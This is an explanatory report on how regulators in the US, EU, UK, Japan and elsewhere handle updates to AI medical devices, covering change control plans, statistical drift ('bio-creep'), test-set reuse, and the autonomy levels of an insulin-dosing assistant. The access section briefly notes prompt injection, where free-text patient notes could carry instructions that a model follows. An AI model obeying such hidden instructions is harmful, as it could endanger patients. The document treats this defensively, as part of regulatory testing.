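The EU has since changed the AI Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The obligations for high-risk AI in medical devices will now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from December 2, 2027.

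During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reported that the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel requirements under both sets of rules, and the Council prevailed.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the Omnibus clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the date of application. The preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. This is difficult for device makers because a product sold before August 2028 may never have had an AI Act assessment in which its maker could set out planned changes. Its first major retraining after that date could therefore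 bring the whole product under the Act.

The second reform, a broad revision of the MDR and the IVDR, is still a proposal. The European Commission set it out in December 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), notified bodies would sort changes into those a maker can carry out without reporting them, those it must report but can carry out without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would also agree on a change control plan. Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* adds that the maker could then carry out the agreed changes, to the device or the quality system, without fresh approval. Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes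 to medical device software classification* (2026) quotes Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, as saying that the idea took "inspiration from the AI Act itself".

This would close most of the gap with the United States, though perhaps slowly and unevenly. Baker McKenzie expects a delay while notified bodies rewrite their procedures and contracts. The MDR has 51 notified bodies, and the Commission complains that their practices diverge, so two companies with similar plans might get different answers.

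The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act, including Article 43(4), does not apply directly, reviving an idea the Council had resisted in the Omnibus. The plan agreed with the notified body would then replace the AI Act's exemption. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said at the conference where Alkhayat spoke that the Act's requirements for medical AI would effectively move into an annex of the device regulations.

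Opponents fear that the change would weaken protection. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, wants devices to remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules (*Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision*, 2026). The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on December 3, 2026 that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Testing companies earn money from such checks, an interest the doctors do not share.

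The warning came on the day Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. A progress report by the Council of the European Union (2026) gave early 2027 as Parliament's target for adopting its position. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Until they do, a European device maker has no change control plan with legal force.

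### The United Kingdom

The MHRA supports PCCPs and helped write the 2023 principles, but British law does not yet provide for them. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, review substantial changes under those regulations. A company can show its approved body a plan, but the plan gives the company no legal right to skip a later review.

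Some medical software in Great Britain is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply, so nobody outside the company authorizes a plan. IMDRF leaves it to manufacturers to ensure that their plans are compatible with this kind of self-certification.

European law also matters in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations, and Great Britain still accepts devices with the European CE mark. If a company sells a CE-marked program in London, its notified body in the EU, rather than the MHRA, may therefore determine how quickly it can update the program.

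### Japan

Japan's scheme, called Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice (IDATEN) in English, took effect in September 2020, more than two years before Congress gave American plans a statutory basis. It covers hardware as well as software.

The maker of an approved device submits a change plan to Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, which reviews it for the health ministry. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them. If the ministry confirms the plan, the maker can develop and test the new version. Instead of applying for approval, the maker then notifies the ministry a set number of days before making the change. During that time, the ministry can stop a change that does not follow the plan. It can also cancel its confirmation, for example if the maker obtained it by deception.

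Japan's procedure differs from the American one mainly in requiring advance notice. If the insulin assistant's retrained model passes its tests, the maker can release it in the United States the same day and file the results in its own records. In Japan, the maker has to send a notice and wait. The wait is short compared with a full review, and it gives the ministry a chance to catch a departure from the plan before patients are exposed to it, which FDA usually lacks. But a notice period is poorly suited to a device that adapts itself every day.

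### Canada, South Korea and China

Canada's approach is close to the American model. Under guidance on machine learning devices that Health Canada finalized in February 2025, manufacturers can include a PCCP in a licence application. The plan should have the same three parts as an American one, and the changes should stay within the device's intended use. South Korea has regulated medical software under a separate statute, the Digital Medical Products Act, since January 2025.

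Under China's 2022 review guidelines, a change to the algorithm itself is a major update and requires a change to the product's registration. Retraining on new data is a major update only if the test results differ significantly from those at the last registration. A maker can therefore carry out routine retraining without a pre-approved plan, but a significant improvement needs review just as a significant decline does. Under an American plan, FDA may have approved such an improvement in advance.

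### Which differences matter in practice

The table compares the rules under which a company could release a planned update.

| | Who approves | What may change | Continued learning | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA, with the device or a later submission | Changes listed in the plan, nearly always within the intended use | Possible in principle; none authorized by November 2024 | Departing from the plan; a change outside it needs its own assessment |
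| EU device law today | Notified body, change by change | No advance permission | No special rule | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2, 2028 | Notified body, at the initial assessment | Changes described in the technical documentation | Expressly covered | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |
| United Kingdom | Approved body, change by change | No advance permission in law | No special rule | Not applicable |
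| Japan | Health ministry, after review by its agency | Changes in the confirmed plan | Hard to combine with advance notice | Cancelled confirmation, or an order to stop a change |

The difference over continued learning has little effect for now, because the European rule does not yet apply to devices. The lack of advance permission in European device law has a much greater effect. A company with an FDA plan can release an update in the United States but must wait for a notified body before releasing it in Europe. It can either delay the American release until both are ready, which gives up the benefit of the plan, or run two versions at once. With two versions, a fault that appears in one market may not exist in the other, and results from American hospitals are weaker evidence about the European product.

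Companies also cannot always reuse a plan in another country without changes. As IMDRF notes, countries differ on which software changes need a submission, and therefore on what belongs in a plan. Some may not allow changes made for a single hospital or patient. If a regulator accepts a device because FDA authorized it, the regulator has to decide whether its acceptance also covers future versions that neither agency will have examined before release.

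## How a series of approved updates can still make a device worse

A device can get steadily worse even if every version its maker releases under a plan passes the agreed tests, because the tests allow small losses that add up. How much worse it can get depends on which version the maker compares each update with, how many updates the maker tries and which cases it tests them on.

### How small losses add up

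The usual test is the non-inferiority test from FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor. That example measured sensitivity, but for programs that give each patient a score, makers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

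Let *d* be the new version's AUC minus the comparator's on the test cases. Let *SE* be the standard error of *d*, which measures how much *d* would typically vary from one set of test cases to another, and let *m* be the non-inferiority margin. The new version passes when

*d − 1.645 × SE > −m*.

The left side is the lower confidence bound of the difference. With the factor 1.645, a version whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The 95% interval in the earlier example uses a factor of 1.96, which makes the test slightly stricter.

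Suppose the margin is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.004, so a version passes if its measured loss is below about 0.0134. Suppose also that each new version is truly 0.008 worse than the one before. Each version will then pass against its predecessor about 91% of the time. The table compares this approach with testing each version against the original, which had an AUC of 0.85.

| Release | True AUC | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original |
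|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.834 | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.826 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.770 | 91% | Practically zero |

If the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, ten releases lower the AUC from 0.85 to 0.77, and the maker needs only about eleven attempts to reach that point. The device then ranks 23% of pairs of patients wrongly, up from 15%. Comparing each version with the original instead almost always stops the decline by the third release. A fixed minimum score, like those in MIM's plan, also stops the decline, but a device that starts well above the minimum can get much worse before reaching it.

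### The study of bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether the same could happen under the update plans the FDA had just proposed. They considered the risk greater for software than for drugs, because companies can change software quickly and easily. A company could cause the decline without intending any harm, for example by switching to fewer or cheaper measurements, or by repeatedly overfitting its model to the training data.

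In the simulations, models classify patients as having a disease or not. At each time step, a developer proposes a new model and can learn from earlier results. New cases with known answers keep arriving, and a fixed policy determines whether the new model replaces the current one. A change is acceptable if it improves sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than 0.05.

The table shows six policies and the average sensitivity of the final model in two of the simulations. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

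| Policy | Rule | Proposals get gradually worse | Proposals improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Release every proposal | Not reported | 0.711 |
| Reset | Test against the latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | Test against the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | Test against every approved model and limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |
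| BABR | As BAC, but allow more errors after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

In the simulation of gradual decline, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one it lowered. Under the Reset policy, the developer got almost nine such updates approved on average, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Under the other policies that included a test, the device stayed close to its original performance.

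If updates are tested only against the original, a device that has become much better than the original can lose most of its gains and still pass. This weakness appeared when the proposals first improved and then alternated between decline and improvement. Under the Baseline policy, the developer released about 42 updates, and the final sensitivity was 0.75, compared with 0.80 under Reset. A plan therefore needs to compare each update with both the original and the best later versions. BAC and BABR do this by comparing each update with every approved version.

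These two policies also limit errors over a series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon define a bad approval as the release of a model that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. BAC ("bad approval count") keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 time steps below a set limit, which was 0.2 in the simulations. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the developer gets that part back when the test falls outside the 15 steps. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") instead limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a developer who demonstrates real progress can try more updates.

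The main drawback of such caution is that patients have a worse device for longer while the developer collects evidence that an update is better. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of cases, which usually improved it. The final sensitivity was about 0.95 under every policy that allowed updates, but the average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under BAC and 0.922 when the developer released every update immediately.

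These results come from simulations that were run 50 times each, and in most of them the patient population stayed the same. The results apply only to devices that regulators judge on the accuracy of their predictions, not to devices that recommend treatment, such as the insulin assistant. Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that BAC and BABR could not limit errors indefinitely without a large loss in the device's average performance over time. They suggested that regulators who want both lasting control of errors and fast approval of good updates might have experts examine the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

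### The number of attempts

Even with a suitable comparator, a maker that tests enough bad updates will eventually get one through by luck. Suppose a maker tests twelve updates, each of which truly loses exactly the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

*1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46*.

If the maker knows that it will test twelve updates, it can divide the 5% by twelve and give each test a 0.42% chance of error, which keeps the total within 5%. This does not work for a plan with no fixed number of updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) solves a similar problem by giving each update a smaller share of the total than the one before. Update number *r* gets a share of 6 ÷ (π²*r*²), and these shares never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. With a total of 5%,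 the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

Later updates therefore face a much stricter test, which is practical only if the test is precise. In the AUC example, a tenth update that is exactly as good as its comparator would still pass 94% of the time with a standard error of 0.004, but only 18% of the time with a standard error of 0.008.

Sun and colleagues designed their method for AI systems that carry out statistical analyses, such as deciding whether two drug products are equivalent. In two examples where the target rate of false positive decisions was 5%, the rate reached 9.8% and 18.3% when every update went live unchecked. With their method, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems had 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with the best choice of valid updates. The method simulates fresh test data for every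 update, whereas a device maker usually has to find new patients and establish the true answer for each.

Choosing among several candidates also raises the chance of error. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a test for updates to systems based on language models that counts only the cases on which exactly one of the current and updated versions is right. An update that is no better than the current version has at most a 10% chance of passing, but with two such candidates, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 20%.

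### Reusing the same test cases

Because cases with reliable answers are expensive to collect, developers want to reuse a test set for several updates. Each score reflects both the model's true performance and luck with those particular cases, so a developer who keeps the changes that raise the score selects for both. After many rounds, the luck accumulates and the score rises above the model's true performance, even if nobody trains the model on the test cases.

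*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and after each pass pushed the model further in the same direction. With a 10% error rate for each test, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

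This developer was trying to overfit, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to ordinary practice. But FDA treats the problem as real for devices with plans. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments in which several types of model scored substantially above their true AUC after they were repeatedly retrained and each version was tested on the same small test set.

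One remedy is to tell developers less about the results, for example by rounding scores, adding random noise or revealing only whether an update passed. In FDA's experiments, one such method, Thresholdout, reduced the bias but made the reported scores less certain.

Another option is to demand stronger evidence for each update. Even a yes-or-no answer affects what the developer tries next, so the number of possible proposals grows quickly. There is one possible first proposal, but there are two possible second proposals, depending on whether the first passed or failed, and four possible third proposals. Over *T* rounds this makes 2*ᵀ* − 1 possible proposals, or 32,767 for 15 rounds. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them would leave each test about 0.0003%, a threshold few good updates could meet.

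Feng, Pennello and colleagues made this correction less severe in three steps:

- *Recycling.* When an update passes, its share of the error allowance goes to later tests.
- *Allowing for similarity.* Successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing several of them adds less risk than testing unrelated models.
- *Writing down a procedure in advance.* The developer specifies exactly how it would update the model if it never saw any test results. The closer the real updates stay to these hypothetical ones, the easier it is for good updates to pass.

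In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, the developer got an average of 2 updates approved with the equal division, 4.5 with recycling, 5 with the allowance for similarity and 5.5 with the advance procedure. The final AUC was 0.75 with the equal division and 0.80 with the advance procedure. The four methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller.

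The third step fits pre-approved plans well because FDA already asks makers to describe how they will retrain a model. A maker that describes the retraining precisely enough to simulate would need fewer new cases to show that its updates are safe.

### When the test set grows old

New test cases solve the problem of overfitting, and a maker needs them anyway as patients, scanners and treatments change. A test set from five years ago may contain few patients on a drug that is now common. But if the maker replaces both the model and the test set, it can't tell which caused a change in the score.

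Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, offer a way to separate the two. All the authors work at FDA. Their method requires the maker to run the old model on the new cases as well. If *S(M | D)* is the score of model *M* on test set *D*, then

*learning = S(new model | new cases) − S(old model | new cases)*

*potential = S(old model | old cases) − S(old model | new cases)*.

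Learning is the gain from changing the model. Potential is the loss the old model would have suffered from the change in cases, and therefore what an update could hope to recover. The overall change in the score equals learning minus potential. In two of their made-up examples, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for opposite reasons:

| | Old model, old cases | Old model, new cases | New model, new cases | Learning | Potential |
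|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases became easier | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The model became better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with the most recent sets given the most weight. It shows whether the model has become worse on patients it used to handle well. Such a decline matters only if the device still serves those kinds of patients.

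Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on X-rays, with 300 test patients at each of five stages. When the patient population changed quickly, the model scored highest at the stage with the easiest new cases, so the high score came more from the cases than from the model. In another experiment, they let only the last layer change. The model's scores fell but retention held steady, which means it kept what it had learned from earlier patients but was failing to adapt to new ones. These measures show why performance changed, but not how large a loss is acceptable.

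Comparing the new version with the original on current patients can also miss a decline, because the original may have become worse. Suppose the original's AUC was 0.85 at authorization and is now 0.78 because treatment has changed. An update with a true AUC of 0.77 is only 0.01 worse than the original is now, so it would pass the earlier test about 80% of the time. But its AUC would be 0.08 below the one on which the regulator based its decision. To prevent this, a plan needs a fixed minimum score on current patients as well as comparisons between versions.

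Changes in the population can also cause the policies against bio-creep to fail. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, which of two models was better kept changing. Average sensitivity was 0.687 under BAC, compared with 0.712 when the first model was left in place. BAC had approved models based on past data that no longer applied.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore proposed a policy that adjusts how cautiously it approves updates. It combines strategies that range from very cautious to very quick, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The device may also withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the worst possible error has a penalty of 1, withholding a prediction has a penalty of 0.2 and the policy allows a margin of 0.05, the expected average penalty never exceeds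 0.25, however poor the proposed updates are. In simulations, the policy approved updates quickly when the population was stable, and withheld predictions more often when performance kept dropping.

This guarantee holds only if the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next. A pandemic could easily break that condition. The policy also needs the true answer for every patient it learns from, and for many devices that answer arrives late or never.

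Sometimes a smaller repair is enough. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats maintenance as a yearly choice between leaving a model alone, recalibrating it, retraining it on the last three years of data, or retraining and then recalibrating it. Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities but keeps cases in the same order, and the paper assumes it costs a fifth as much as retraining. The heart-disease model that still predicts a 10% risk after better treatment has cut it to 7% might need only recalibration. But AUC depends only on that order, so a plan with AUC as its only criterion could not detect a harmful recalibration. Such a plan also needs a test of whether predicted risks match observed rates.

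### Harm that an average hides

An update can improve a device overall but make it much worse for some patients. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a disease, 100 of whom belong to a minority group.

| | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 patients) | 810 (90%) | 828 (92%) |
| Minority (100 patients) | 90 (90%) | 78 (78%) |
| All (1,000 patients) | 900 (90%) | 906 (90.6%) |

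Overall sensitivity rises slightly, so the new version would easily pass a non-inferiority test on the whole set. But in the minority group, missed cases rise from 10 to 22.

Testing each group separately would be a safeguard, but such tests are unreliable when a group is small. Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one in the minority group, and the two versions disagree on about 10 of the 100 patients. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the new version would pass only about one time in five. For a 90% chance of passing, the maker would need about 950 patients with the disease from that group. A maker that insists on a strict test for every group may therefore be unable to release good updates. If it uses a wide margin for small groups instead, it accepts more risk for those patients, about whom it has the least data.

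Testing more groups also raises the chance that at least one harmless update fails by luck, so the maker has to choose the groups carefully and in advance. Statisticians are working on such tests. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a check against false improvements and evaluates it on past clinical data. It also cites a method by Zhang, Wu and Qian for certifying upgrades on each slice of the data, with the old model as a fallback.

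### What regulators ask for and what they leave open

The texts of FDA and IMDRF address most of these problems, but seldom with a number or a method.

| Problem | What the regulators' texts recommend | What the maker has to propose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | FDA: test against both the original and the latest version | Which comparisons an update must pass |
| Margin | IMDRF: criteria should be clinically meaningful | The size of the margin |
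| Repeated attempts | FDA: state how often updates are likely | Whether to correct for the number of tests |
| Reuse of test cases | FDA: explain how developers will be kept from learning too much about them | The method, and when to retire a test set |
| Ageing test cases | FDA: explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data | When to replace them, and whether to rerun old versions |
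| Subgroups | FDA: identify the high-risk groups to evaluate | The margin and number of patients for each group |
| Cumulative change | FDA: describe the combined effect of all planned changes; IMDRF: also monitor cumulative changes | A limit on the total loss |

FDA recommends these safeguards but does not require them, and IMDRF asks for the cumulative impact of all changes only "where possible". Section 515C itself sets no performance requirements. FDA also lists the question of how much change is acceptable among the gaps in its scientific knowledge.

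An authorized plan binds the maker to the criteria in the plan, so FDA's reviewers have their best opportunity to correct a weak comparator or a wide margin before they authorize the plan.

A later authorization can also change the baseline for later updates. FDA defines the original device as the version without any of the planned changes. If a maker gets an updated device cleared with a new plan, the updated device presumably becomes the original for that plan. If each plan allows a loss of 0.02 in AUC from its own original, four successive plans could allow a loss of 0.08, the same as the ten small steps above. FDA reviews the device's current performance at each new submission, but its reviewers could notice the decline only if they compare it with that of the first authorized version as well as the most recent one.

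## Whether a plan can cover changes in autonomy and access

An insulin assistant that places its own orders may choose the same doses as an earlier version that only displayed suggestions, and would then pass any accuracy test against that version. But the change affects who can stop a wrong dose, and how quickly. A PCCP would therefore need other tests to cover a change in autonomy or access.

Some changes in access fit FDA's guidance on plans, which allows new inputs and compatible equipment. The guidance does not list changes in autonomy, which FDA has only recently begun to discuss.

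### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. FDA left open whether the law already allows the approaches it describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thought the ideas about review before sale fit existing procedures, but those about monitoring after sale might need new powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) pointed out that formal policy could be years away, since FDA's 2019 discussion paper on machine learning led to guidance only several years later.

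FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. One is the activity, which has four positions according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026):

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem;
- action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action under a health professional's supervision;
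- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, ranks high even though the software only provides information.

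FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction does not make it less directive. A conversation that starts with general information can also become more directive, so a chatbot can move along the activity axis within a single session, without an update.

Lenz compared the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The further a function moves towards autonomy, the less oversight it gets and the more likely a wrong output is to cause harm. But Covington noted that FDA has not matched the grid to its three device classes or stated how much evidence each region would require. The maker of the insulin assistant therefore cannot tell from the grid whether moving one position needs a new submission.

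FDA lists ten elements of testing, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. One element, agentic competence, covers systems that plan and carry out several steps. Testers would check whether the system plans within its safety limits, recognizes when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before doing something irreversible. For example, they might disconnect the insulin assistant's glucose sensor and check that the assistant holds back the next order. All the tests apply to the finished device as hospitals will use it, including its tools and permissions, and not to the foundation model alone.

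Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA also asks whether multi-step action, external tools and fewer opportunities for human review require extra evaluation or oversight. FDA proposes no separate framework for systems with these features, some of which may not be devices. For changes after release, including a supplier's changes to a foundation model, the options range from a record in the maker's own files to advance authorization, with PCCPs as one option in between.

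### What industry, clinicians and patients want

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Otherwise, it argued, companies would describe similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It opposed using the grid as a new classification system or to automatically trigger a particular review route. It also warned that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design devices to fit a category instead of to address the risk. For example, the maker of the insulin assistant could claim that doctors supervise it because they have one minute to cancel each order.

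The Chamber also wanted the assessment of consequences to account for any human reviewer between the output and the patient, including the reviewer's qualifications. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that companies are best equipped to evaluate their products and should be responsible for the products' safety and performance. The two positions conflict when a company's safety case depends on a doctor catching errors, because the company would get credit for the doctor's check, but doctors do not want to be held responsible for the errors they miss.

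Patient groups have generally asked for more oversight. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need greater oversight even when companies do not market them for health.

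Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device lobby AdvaMed considered FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology, a professional body, wanted the agency to update its pathways to market.

### Five steps of autonomy

The table uses the insulin assistant to show where a plan might stop applying. The assistant's authorized function, suggesting doses, is one of the five steps. FDA has published no such list, so the last column is an inference from its general rules.

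| Step | What the assistant does | Main evidence needed | Could a plan hold the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows glucose trends and warns of likely lows | Accuracy of the trends and warnings | Probably, as a fallback from a higher step |
| Recommend | Suggests a dose | Agreement with specialists' doses | Already authorized |
| Act after approval | Fills in an order for the doctor to sign | Correct patient, drug and time; how often doctors sign wrong orders | Possibly, if the authorized use includes preparing orders |
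| Act unless vetoed | Places an order that takes effect after 15 minutes unless a doctor stops it | How often doctors see and stop wrong orders in time | Unlikely |
| Act alone | Places an order that no doctor reviews | Results for patients when nobody checks | Only if FDA has already authorized this use |

At the lowest step, the assistant might not be a device. US law excludes some software that supports a health professional's judgement, if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. A product that starts at this step may need its first authorization when it becomes more directive. Until then it has no plan to use, because a plan requires an authorized device.

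If the software fills in an order for a doctor to sign, the patients, users and medical purpose stay the same, and a doctor still decides each dose, so the maker could argue that the change is within the intended use. However, signing a completed order takes less thought than reading a suggestion and entering a dose. Accuracy tests would not measure the effect of that convenience, so the plan would need a study of doctors using the new screen.

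With a veto, the assistant acts unless the doctor objects, so it in effect acts alone when the doctor is busy with another patient. FDA's "supervised" position presumably includes both approval and veto, though they differ greatly in risk. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who reviews the logs afterwards, and treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the relevant safety variable. Rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect within an hour or two, so reviewing the logs the next morning would be too late.

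If the assistant acted without the doctor's approval, it would contradict a label that leaves decisions to the doctor. The change could also move the assistant from FDA's device type for software that recommends insulin adjustments to its type for software that controls delivery. Both types are in class II, so the official risk class might stay the same even though the evidence and the intended use would change. A plan for a 510(k) device cannot include a new intended use.

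The maker could instead seek authorization for the highest step at the start and use the plan to control how quickly hospitals reach it. For example, FDA might authorize autonomous orders for adults on general wards, while the plan requires every hospital to begin by having doctors approve the orders. But before selling the device, the maker would then need evidence that autonomous ordering is safe, which it had hoped to gather later.

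### Three kinds of access

Some changes in what a system can read fit a plan well. If the assistant receives the same glucose readings through a new connection, the maker can check that the values match. Adding one new measurement, such as kidney function, is harder but still testable. Giving the assistant all of a patient's free-text notes is harder still to plan for, because nobody can list in advance what they contain. A note may be out of date, refer to a relative or include text that the model treats as an instruction. FDA's proposed tests cover "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

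A new tool can also be narrow or broad. A plan could name a unit converter and include a test for each conversion. A tool for messaging nurses would let the assistant take action, even if the assistant's label still described it as advisory, so adding that tool would require the evidence for a higher step of autonomy.

Whether a plan can cover write access depends on who or what reads the assistant's entries. A plan might allow the assistant to store suggestions in a separate field marked as its own. It probably could not allow changes to the medication list, because nurses and other programs act on that list. An entry there can work as an order even though the assistant has no permission to place orders.

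### What FDA cleared in UpDoc

FDA has handled some of these questions for a real insulin product. On December 23, 2025, it cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, together with a PCCP. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A cloud program applies the clinician's rule to these reports to calculate the next dose, and the app tells the patient what to take.

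UpDoc acts quite independently in the sense that it adjusts doses without a clinician approving each one. But it has little discretion, because the clinician has fixed the rule it follows. An adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician sets another limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a clinician's review.

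The evidence for UpDoc consisted of software, cybersecurity and usability tests and a comparison with d-Nav, an older dose calculator. The company did no clinical testing. The FDA placed UpDoc under a regulation for lung-function calculators, in a category it uses for drug dose calculators.

Accounts conflict on whether UpDoc is a generative AI device. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. But a spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. FDA's clearance documents describe a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and do not mention a language model or generative AI.

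Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumed that the announcement referred to the December clearance. It also cited a patent in which a language model conducts the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm sets the dose, though the product may not work as the patent describes. The documents show that FDA cleared a conversational interface to a dose calculator with fixed rules, but not that it evaluated a language model. The two public statements could both be true if the department counts only devices whose medical function relies on generative AI.

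FDA's *510(k) SUBSTANTIAL EQUIVALENCE DETERMINATION DECISION SUMMARY* refers to six categories of change in UpDoc's plan but lists five:

- default settings and clinical definitions, including the highest dose a clinician can set;
- newly approved insulins and updated dosing ranges;
- dosing features for meals and "sliding scales", which match doses to glucose levels;
- languages, layout and appearance;
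- new ways of receiving data, such as Apple HealthKit.

Every change must pass all the software tests. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the same inputs must still always give the same dose. The plan therefore allows the app to obtain data in new ways but not to take over the clinician's choice of rule. It also allows the company to change one of its own safety limits, the highest dose a clinician can set, and the public documents give no ceiling for that change.

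### Limits that a plan can contain

UpDoc's rules are enforceable because a tester can tell whether the software has broken them. "The assistant uses its tools appropriately" would be too vague. For the hospital assistant, a plan could contain limits such as these:

- *Permitted tools.* The assistant may read glucose, meals, insulin doses and kidney function. It may write only to its own field in the record.
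- *Dose limits.* No single order may exceed 10 units.
- *Required approval.* A doctor must sign any order for a patient whose glucose has fallen quickly in the past hour.
- *Staged release.* The assistant starts on one ward, and the maker extends it only after a set number of orders without a serious error.

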